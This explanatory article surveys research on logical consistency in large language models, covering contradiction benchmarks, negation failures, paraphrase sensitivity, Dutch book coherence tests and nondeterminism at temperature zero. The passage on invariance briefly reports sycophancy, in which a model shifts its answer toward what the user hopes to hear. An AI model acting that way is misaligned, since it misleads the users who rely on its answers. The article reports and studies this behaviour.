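# Internal consistency and logical coherence in large language models and in human reasoning

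## What consistency means and how a language model produces an answer

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give inconsistent answers to related questions. People contradict themselves too. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and psychologists all study the problem, partly because a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one.

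Suppose someone asks two models the same four yes-or-no questions, each in a new conversation. The answers all depend on one fact, the year Marie Curie died.

| Question | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Marie Curie die in 1934? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the Second World War begin in 1939? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did Curie die before the war began? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was Curie alive when the war began? | No | Yes | Yes |

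None of the answers looks odd on its own, and someone who half remembers Curie's life might give any of them. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The two dates together entail that Curie died before the war, which entails that she was not alive when it began. Model A's last answer therefore cannot be true if its other three are, so Model A is inconsistent even though most of its answers are right.

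Model B never contradicts itself, and all of its answers would be true if Curie had lived until 1944. But its accuracy, or agreement with the facts, is low because it gets three of the four questions wrong.

Coherence requires more than consistency. A statement about Curie's death and a statement about the depth of Lake Baikal are consistent because they are unrelated. In a coherent set of statements, probabilities or preferences, the members also support one another and obey the rules that link them. Researchers do not all use the words this way. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict others.

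### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests check logical relations between answers. If a model judges both a statement p and its negation, it should affirm exactly one of them, which logicians write p ⊕ ¬p. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a failure by LLaMA-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Macaw, an older question-answering model, failed on entailment. It affirmed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. Both models are now outdated, but the tests still take the same form.

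Invariance means giving the same answer when a question changes only in ways that should not matter. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write this condition in *Position* as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer and g is the change. The change might be a paraphrase, or a remark that reveals what the user hopes to hear. When a model violates the condition by shifting its answer toward the user's opinion, researchers call this sycophancy.

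Whether the answer should change depends on g. If a user adds that the patient is a child, the recommended dose should change. For changes like this, Pres and colleagues give a companion condition, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the answer. Inserting "not" into a yes-or-no question should flip the answer, so the albatross test fits this condition too.

Many questions call for a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no. Probabilistic coherence requires that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen, that no probability falls below 0, and that a certainty gets probability 1. The probabilities of an event and its negation must therefore sum to 1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, state these rules as one condition: a set of stated probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution over the possible outcomes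 would produce all of them. They point out that coherence has little to do with being right, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent.

The basic condition for preferences is transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, where ≻ means "is preferred to". *Aligning with Logic* (2024) represents each preference as an arrow between two items, so a violation appears as a loop. Someone whose preferences form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, should be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a preferred item. After three swaps, they will have the original item back and three fewer pennies. Economists call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

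When a model chooses among bundles of goods at given prices, consistency requires more than transitivity. For this case, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Choosing bundle X when Y was affordable reveals a preference for X over Y, and such preferences can form chains. Afriat's condition is that if a chain leads from X to Y, the chooser never takes Y when X would have cost strictly less. Choices meet this condition if and only if they maximise some utility function that always counts more as better. This equivalence appeals to Andrews because once a model passes, no further test of the same choices can show it to be irrational in this sense, although it could still be pursuing something terrible.

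### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. If a degree of belief of 0.51 makes 51 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1, the agent will pay a total of $1.02 to bet on both. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses two cents, though each bet looked fair by itself. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that probabilities allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent.

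Andrews and Sarkar apply the same reasoning to a model's forecasts of a stock's daily return, measured in standard deviations. In one case, which they picked because it was particularly incoherent, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. Suppose each bet is priced at the model's probability and pays 1 if it wins. A bettor who buys the two narrow bets and sells the wide one keeps 0.0334 whatever happens, because one narrow bet pays exactly what the bettor owes on the wide bet if the return lands in the wide range, and no bet pays if it lands outside.

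If a one-unit stake is split equally among the three bets, the sure profit is about 0.011 units. The same figure measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, because raising each of the two narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes them add up, and no set of smaller adjustments would.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a sure loss of this kind shows that someone is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that a bookie who took the opposite side of every bet would give that person a sure gain. The threat of a loss is even weaker for a language model, which has no money to lose. Andrews and Sarkar accordingly treat the profit as a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return, and the objection does not apply to this use. This does not settle whether norms of rational belief apply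 to models at all.

### From a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" should get a high probability. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across a body of text often totaling trillions of words.

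To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text so far and runs the network again on the longer text. The choice usually involves chance, so engineers call it sampling. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, two runs of the same question will disagree 42 percent of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks unlikely tokens, and Novikova and colleagues warn that testers who set it high may create inconsistency that ordinary use would not show. A system that always picked the most likely token could still contradict itself, for example by answering Yes to both of the last two questions about Curie.

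This is because those two questions start two separate computations. Both use the same weights, so both can draw on whatever training stored about Curie. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that every new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. The answer to one question is not part of the input to the other, and no step in either computation compares the two answers. Some products copy notes from past conversations into the prompt, where they become input like any other text. Within a single conversation, however, the earlier answer is part of the text that the network reads.

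This difference can be large. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return. The answers were clearly incoherent when each question was asked in a separate session, but the incoherence fell almost to zero when all 14 were in one prompt.

Post-training makes the pretrained network follow instructions. Developers train it further on example prompts with good responses, and then on rewards, which are often based on human rankings of its answers. None of this necessarily makes separate answers consistent with each other. Pres and colleagues write the standard objective for learning from examples as maximising the sum of log p(y | x) over pairs of inputs x and target answers y. Each term involves one input and one answer. Training may therefore correct a wrong answer about Curie if that question is in the data, but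 no term measures whether two answers contradict each other. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can still emerge from such training if the model is flexible enough and the data are regular and varied enough.

Reasoning models have had a further kind of post-training that teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If asked whether Curie was alive in 1939, such a model can first write down the year she died and then use it to answer. But the steps don't carry over to other runs, which may produce different ones.

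Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. They had a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model reason about cases such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

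### What "belief" means for a model

Saying that Model B believes Curie survived into the war is convenient, but Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state inside a model should meet, at least to a degree, before anyone treats it as a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, which for them covers consistency with logic, with the rules of probability and across rewordings. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for sentences on different subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the model must use it, so that altering the state changes the output appropriately.

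Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes, small programs that other researchers had trained to tell truth from falsehood using a model's internal activity. The probes scored above 80 percent on a dataset of common facts, but accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent once the dataset included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences.

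Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. Smolin and Wilder offer some evidence that it can, at least if "belief" means only a quantity that predicts behaviour. They gave models 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

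For questions about consistency, it is enough to say that a model believes something to the extent that its answers fit that belief across wordings, occasions and related questions. This resembles dispositionalism in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates that view with Robert Stalnaker's account, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Defining belief this way leaves open whether the model is conscious or has any other inner life. A model can also play a character on request, so Andrews suggests testing coherence within one fixed role. It is not clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree.

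On this view, a belief can be strong without being stable, a distinction that *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also draws. A model may give a claim a probability of 95 percent in one conversation and abandon it when the wording changes. Donald Davidson, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite, held that attitudes that fail to fit together would not be beliefs at all. Model A may therefore hold two conflicting beliefs about Curie or no settled belief, and four answers are too few to tell which. One would have to ask again, with different wording and on other occasions, and see whether the same conflict recurred.

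## Contradictions between answers to logically related questions

A conflict like the one between Model A's answers about Marie Curie might be a slip. To measure how often models contradict themselves, researchers generate many small sets of questions whose logical links they know in advance. They put each question to the model in a new session and check whether the answers are consistent.

### How a test works

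A few logical rules link the questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses transitivity, implication, negation and mutual exclusivity, which means that two statements cannot both be true. Replacing the variables in a rule with ordinary words produces questions whose answers constrain each other, whatever the facts are.

Swapping the two halves of "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and negating both gives the contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". In standard logic, a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so there are only four combinations of true and false to consider.

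| Raining? | Ground wet? | If raining, then wet | If not wet, then not raining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | True | True |

The last two columns match in every row, so a model that affirms the conditional in one session and denies its contrapositive in another has contradicted itself.

Testing transitivity takes three questions. If a model answers that event A came before event B, that B came before C, and that C came before A, no timeline fits all three answers. Six of the eight possible sets of answers match an order of the events, so a model that guessed at random would look consistent three times out of four. Random guesses are less likely to look consistent when there are more events. Five events give ten pairs to compare, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers match an order.

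Checking larger sets of answers calls for a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which every formula in a list is true and can prove that none exists. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 case files on matters such as scheduling and access control, with sets of about five questions each. For each question, the model had to answer whether the case file proves a statement, rules it out or leaves it open. The researchers had the model restate each answer as a formula, added the formulas to the premises and ran the solver. In one example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap and later that the room stays within its capacity. Either answer looks fine alone, but the overlap would put the room over capacity.

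### Accuracy per question and consistency per set

A model can answer most questions correctly and still make at least one error in most sets of questions. If it answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers all k questions in a set correctly with probability pᵏ.

| Accuracy per question | All right, 2 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
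| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* describes ConsistencyBench, a test with 1,904 questions grouped into 493 sets, covering six categories of formal and everyday reasoning. The best of 18 models, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0 percent of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7 percent of the sets. The other models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

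Most of that 36-point gap comes from arithmetic, not from a separate defect in the model's logic. The sets average 3.9 questions, and 0.83 to the power 3.9 is about 0.49. If errors were independent, about 49 percent of sets would contain no errors and so be consistent, only slightly more than GPT-4.1's result.

The same explanation does not work for the worst model, whose gap was 57 points. With sets of this size, independent errors at a uniform rate can produce a gap of at most about 46 points, whatever the accuracy. This model's errors must have been spread across the sets more evenly than they would be by chance, which would happen if most sets contained one kind of question that it tends to get wrong.

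*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* measures contradictions more directly, counting only cases in which a model affirms every premise in separate sessions and then denies the conclusion they entail. Across 3,200 sets and seven models, the rate ranged from 17 to 58 percent, depending on the number of reasoning steps and the logical structure. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, also found models least consistent on complex claims built with "and", "or" and "not".

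A set of answers can also be consistent but wrong, as Model B's were. When DeepSeek-R1 answered Salla and colleagues' questions directly, it got 80 percent of them right. With about five questions per set, only 32 percent of sets would be entirely right if errors were independent, yet the solver found 56 percent of sets consistent. One reason is that an answer of "unknown" can't contradict any other answer. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect consistency score, so these scores mean little unless researchers also report how often models decline to answer. In the runs Salla and colleagues compared, the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16 and 19 percent.

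### Negation and contrapositives

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tried to find which logical operations cause models to answer inconsistently. They wrote 350 questions and reworded each in four ways, making 350 families of five questions. Most rewordings leave the right answer unchanged. For example, one original question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The double negation asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", and the answer is still yes. Another rewording inserts a single "not", which reverses the answer. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

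| Model | Original right (%) | Family passes (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Double negation (%) | Passive voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
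| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Independent errors explain very little here. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered the rewordings as accurately as the originals, about 95 percent of families would have passed, but only 60.3 percent did. It got 1.1 percent of the originals wrong, so in at least 38 percent of families it answered the original correctly and a reworded version incorrectly, which is a real contradiction. Contrapositive rewordings caused the most difficulty, and passive-voice rewordings caused almost none.

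The larger GPT-5.4 did much better overall but passed only half of the 50 families on nested negation, where a question may stack up to three negations on a simple fact such as "cats are mammals". These questions are arguably flawed, because English speakers use "no" both to deny a negative statement and to agree with it, and many would hesitate over the double negation about the wet ground. But o4-mini got 98 percent of the double negations right, so it was possible to work out the intended reading.

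Models can fail when a single "not" is added to an open-ended question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and asked eight models each question separately. Almost any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer to the negated question. Their 105,048 examples cover general facts, fictional worlds and the content of pictures.

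Yoon and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. When the question was negated, the worst model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its answer in 28.9 percent of these cases, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, did so in 62.6 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 percent. The changed answers were nearly always of the right type, such as another city, so the models had not simply misunderstood what kind of answer the question called for. Ignorance did not cause the repeated answers either, because models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

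These rates are hard to reconcile with Gu and Chen's, where GPT-5.4 correctly answered both the original question and the version with a single added "not" in 98.6 percent of families. The difference probably comes from the question format rather than the models' age, since GPT-5.6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.4. To answer a negated yes-or-no question, a model only has to switch between "yes" and "no", but a negated open question requires it to reject the answer most strongly associated with the subject and find another. People also rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model could treat the "not" as a typing error. The study therefore gives good evidence that models handle negation unreliably, but its rates probably overstate how often they fail in ordinary use.

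### Dates, maps and family trees

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had 12 models compare every pair of items in a list, in both orders. One list had 20 artworks, another 20 historical figures and a third 20 more recent figures, and the models had to say which item in each pair came first. Two other lists covered the relative positions of American cities and states. The inconsistency score is roughly the smallest share of answers that would have to be reversed for all the answers to fit a single order. Finding that minimum takes too much computation on long lists, so the published scores are upper limits.

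No model was consistent throughout. DeepSeek-R1 had inconsistency scores of 3.7 percent on artworks, 9.5 percent on the older historical figures and 1.1 percent on the recent ones, such as Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs. Small models were far worse, with scores of 23 to 64 percent on artworks. Many models also confused east and west, because longitudes in the United States are negative and −91 is further west than −82.

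In the family-tree task, each model received ten statements about 11 people across four generations, such as "A is the daughter of F", and had to work out how each person was related to the others. The statements determine every relationship, so the score is an error rate. It was 2.0 percent for o4-mini, 9.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.7 percent for GPT-4o. Some of the errors also contradict each other. For example, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that E was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

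Models have trouble with real dates partly because they don't recall them reliably, and a model may give the same artwork different dates in different sessions. But better recall does not always make a model more consistent. When Lin and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2-7B on the correct dates and locations, it recalled more of them, yet its comparisons became less consistent on all five lists.

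In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tried to measure consistency independently of knowledge. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option counts as correct, then measured whether the belief behind a model's choice persists as the text continues. They call this belief consistency and distinguish it from superficial consistency, which is the absence of visible logical errors.

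Size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. A model can apparently stick to its choices and still reason badly from them. If so, counting contradictory answers alone cannot show whether a model's beliefs are unstable or its inferences are faulty.

### Failing to notice a contradiction in a text

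Contradicting oneself is different from overlooking a contradiction in someone else's writing. To spot someone else's contradiction, a model only has to compare statements that are all in one prompt. Several tests measure only this ability, although their designers describe them as measuring consistency.

*LogiConBench* (2026) is the largest of these benchmarks. A program combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and records how the truth of each result depends on the others. It then draws two to five statements, works out which combinations of true and false are possible, and uses templates to turn the formulas into English. The published collection has 280,000 samples, and the method can generate an unlimited number more.

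The test covered fourteen models. When judging whether a single given combination was contradictory, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, had accuracies mostly between 85 and 95 percent. Some weaker models could hardly distinguish contradictory combinations from consistent ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given five statements and no worked examples, called almost every combination consistent, so it was right about 95.1 percent of the consistent combinations and 2.4 percent of the contradictory ones.

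Listing every possible combination was much harder. GPT-5 produced a complete and correct list for only 34 percent of samples on average, even with worked examples, and most models managed less than 1 percent. Part of the reason is again that one mistake makes the whole list wrong, and five statements have 32 combinations of true and false. But this doesn't fully explain the results even for two statements, which have only four combinations. GPT-5 judged single combinations of two statements correctly 93.2 percent of the time, so about 75 percent of its lists would have been correct if its errors were independent, but only 41 percent were. Models often left out combinations, repeated them or used the wrong format, so the task tests systematic listing as well as logic.

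Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, put a contradiction inside a chain of reasoning. Their prompts use meaningless names in a series of statements such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", then state that X0 holds and ask about the last link. Most of the 16 open-weight models could follow such a chain for 128 steps with few or no errors. The researchers then shortened the chain to five steps, added a premise that denied the second link, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven conversational models almost never gave that answer and usually replied "True". The nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5 and 72.5 percent of the time.

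The scoring rule may make these results look worse than they are. The prompt included "Indeterminate" as an option but no instruction to use it when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a statement that a model marks "True" does follow from them. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their experiment shows that conversational models continue along the chain without flagging the conflict, but not whether these models would have spotted it if asked to look for one.

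Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects on a map and asked them to say so if the statements were inconsistent. The models' results were barely related to how consistent their own answers about dates were.

| Model | Own inconsistency, artworks (%) | Own inconsistency, recent figures (%) | Planted contradictions noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 1.1 | 15.0 |
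| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 58.4 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 3.7 | 99.0 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 14.5 | 91.3 |

GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself about dates, but it also rarely noticed a contradiction on the map. The two small reasoning models often contradicted themselves about dates but often noticed a contradiction on the map. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in subject as well as in kind, but it is a good reason not to use a model's ability to avoid contradictions as a measure of its ability to notice them.

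Noticing contradictions in ordinary prose is also hard. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, was right about 74 percent of the time when judging whether a document contradicted itself, and wrongly flagged about 30 percent of the consistent documents. Judgements about contradiction can themselves be inconsistent. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that when the two sentences in mathematical examples were swapped, 49 of 495 contradictions were judged to hold in only one direction. Human annotators did worse in an earlier study of everyday sentences.

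Models can also contradict themselves when they judge their own work. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models commonly write a correct proof and then reject it when asked to check it in a separate session. The models then produced the same proof again, which a person who really thought it was faulty would not do. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports similar checks on simpler material, in 3,951 trials. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 produced an example with a list of its attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

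### Whether written-out reasoning helps

The studies seem to disagree about whether models contradict themselves less when they write out their reasoning. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between telling a conversational model to think step by step and training a model to reason at length before it answers.

The instruction alone does little. In Gu and Chen's test, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate from 60.3 to 61.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In Salla and colleagues' test, it raised the share of consistent sets by four percentage points in each of five models, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 56 to 60 percent. Taking a majority vote over 20 written-out attempts at each question brought DeepSeek-R1 to 63 percent, while using the solver to find and repair conflicts brought it to 94 percent.

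Trained reasoning can improve results much more, but not for every model or type of question. The high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's overall pass rate from 60.3 to 85.4 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 percent because two large changes cancelled out. Its pass rate rose from 50 to 94 percent on nested negation but fell from 92 to 20 percent on quantifier questions, which involve "all" and "some". With the quantifier questions excluded, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's overall pass rate from 85.7 to 97.7 percent.

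GPT-5.4's performance on quantifiers dropped sharply because it too often failed to give a definite answer. With reasoning on, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Huang, Hou and colleagues describe the same failure in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, where a model answers "Unknown" even though the premises determine the answer.

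At least some of GPT-5.4's failures on this test were contradictions. If it had declined to answer all five versions of a question, it would have failed without contradicting itself. But it declined 38 of the 50 double negations and only 24 of the 50 originals, so in at least 14 families it answered the original but said that an equivalent question had no answer. Some of the caution might be defensible, because a model that reasons at length could hesitate over inferences that are valid in one system of logic but not in another, if the test contains any. For example, "All unicorns are white" entails "Some unicorns are white" in Aristotle's logic but not in modern logic, because there may be no unicorns.

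In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested four models on 120 pairs of questions. Step-by-step prompting reduced contradictions between answers to deductive questions, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, but increased them for abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of some evidence.

This pattern makes sense if reasoning improves consistency mainly by making each answer more likely to be right. Separate sessions cannot see each other's answers, but good reasoning leads them to the same one when a problem has a single right answer that the model can work out from the prompt. When several explanations are defensible, each session can settle on a different one. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that the probabilities a model gave depended heavily on the reasoning it happened to write first. Reasoning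 also cannot supply a date that the model never learned. That would explain why o4-mini made few errors on the family tree, where the prompt contained everything it needed, but was less consistent than GPT-4o about the dates of artworks.

Template language accounts for less of the disagreement than one might expect. *LogiConBench* used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,000 sets of statements in more natural English. Large models did almost as well on the rewritten sets, but small models did clearly worse, so the stiff wording seems to make the test easier for small models. Replacing the content with common knowledge or obvious falsehoods also made little difference, whereas people often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

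Newer models avoid many of the old failures. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95 percent on earlier consistency benchmarks, some of which test simple facts about everyday things, like the albatross and magpie questions. On the harder tests, however, newer models do not always score better. The older o4-mini beat GPT-5.4 in Gu and Chen's test, and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ConsistencyBench. None of the published scores cited here come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better on puzzles that extended reasoning can solve. It is harder to predict whether they would also give consistent answers about an obscure date or the best explanation of some evidence.

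## Answers that change with wording, repetition or conversation

A model can also give different answers to what is effectively the same question. To find out when this happens, researchers ask the question more than once, changing one thing between attempts.

| What changes | What stays fixed | How researchers score agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The meaning of the question, the model and its settings | Share of questions that get the same answer in every version |
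| The settings, such as hidden instructions | The model and the questions | Share of related answers that contradict each other |
| Nothing, because the same prompt runs again | Everything the user controls | Number of different answers |
| The earlier conversation | The final question | Share of answers that differ from the original one |

### Different wording

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests. They then gave the originals and paraphrases to 34 models. They kept the options in the same order and always took the model's most likely answer, so option order and random sampling could not explain a change in answer. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending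 on the test, but rarely gave three or four different answers to the same question.

A model can score well on this measure by always picking the same option number. Paraphrasing a question never changes such a model's answer, which is right about a quarter of the time. The five least accurate models had almost identical scores on all six tests, between 22 and 27 percent, which suggests that they answered this way. This may partly explain why, among small models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among models with 16 billion weights or more, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79.

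Paraphrasing also lowered most models' scores. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a test with fixed wording can still rank models correctly while overstating how good they are.

The researchers had not checked the paraphrases by hand, so some answers may have changed because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the question. The models are also old, and many are small. In a more recent test, Gu and Chen reworded sentences into the passive voice and checked them by hand, and these rewordings caused few errors. The passive is a milder change than a free paraphrase, but the comparison suggests that wording alone now matters less than it did, unless the new wording also adds negations.

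### Different settings

A chatbot's answer also depends on text that the user may never see. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and may tell the model to reason step by step. Subramaniam's test of paired questions used six configurations, which varied the system prompt and the instruction to reason step by step. The two answers in a pair contradicted each other about twice as often when they came from different configurations as when they came from the same one.

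The same-configuration rate makes this result informative, because models contradict themselves even when the settings stay the same. Answers to questions about the best explanation of some evidence were the most fragile, and step-by-step prompting made them more sensitive to a change of configuration. If the pattern holds in commercial use, two products built on the same model will contradict each other more often than either contradicts itself.

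### The same prompt again

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt even without sampling, the obvious cause of such variation. Setting the temperature to 0 switches sampling off, so the system always takes the most likely token and should produce the same text on every run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0.

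The variation starts with rounding. Running a language model involves a huge number of additions, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, the order of those additions can affect the total. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order of the additions varies with the number of other people using the service. A server processes requests in batches, and its programs split up the additions differently for large and small batches. Users can't control the batch size, so the effect looks random. Many engineers thought the order varied because the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines found that the chip gives exactly the same result whenever it repeats the same computation on the same data.

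These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two texts differ by a token, the model continues each from different preceding text, so the differences can grow.

Thinking Machines rewrote the programs so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a speed test with a smaller model.

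Identical output is a stricter standard than consistency. A sentence that names Queens differs from a version that names New York City, but both are true because Queens is part of the city. Identical output is also a narrower standard, because a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may give a different one when a single word changes. Switching sampling off can also hide a problem. If a user's objection makes a model change its answer in 20 percent of runs, the most likely response is still to keep it, and a test at temperature 0 may record no failures. For this reason, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sampled 20 responses to every prompt. Researchers can also use repeated runs to measure error incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run.

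### Ordinary meaning in law

Some American judges have begun to consult language models about what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, heard a case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Dictionaries did not settle the question, so Newsom and a law clerk asked ChatGPT. Newsom thinks a model trained on so much everyday writing may show how people ordinarily use a word, but he does not want models to decide cases.

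Carissa Chen, a law and economics student, tested how stable models' answers are to questions from the history of legal interpretation. According to Harvard Law School, which hosted a panel discussion of the work, Chen put 100 questions to 16 commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model received each question about 500 times, for a total of more than 800,000 queries. Chen found that the same model might answer a question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also influenced answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable.

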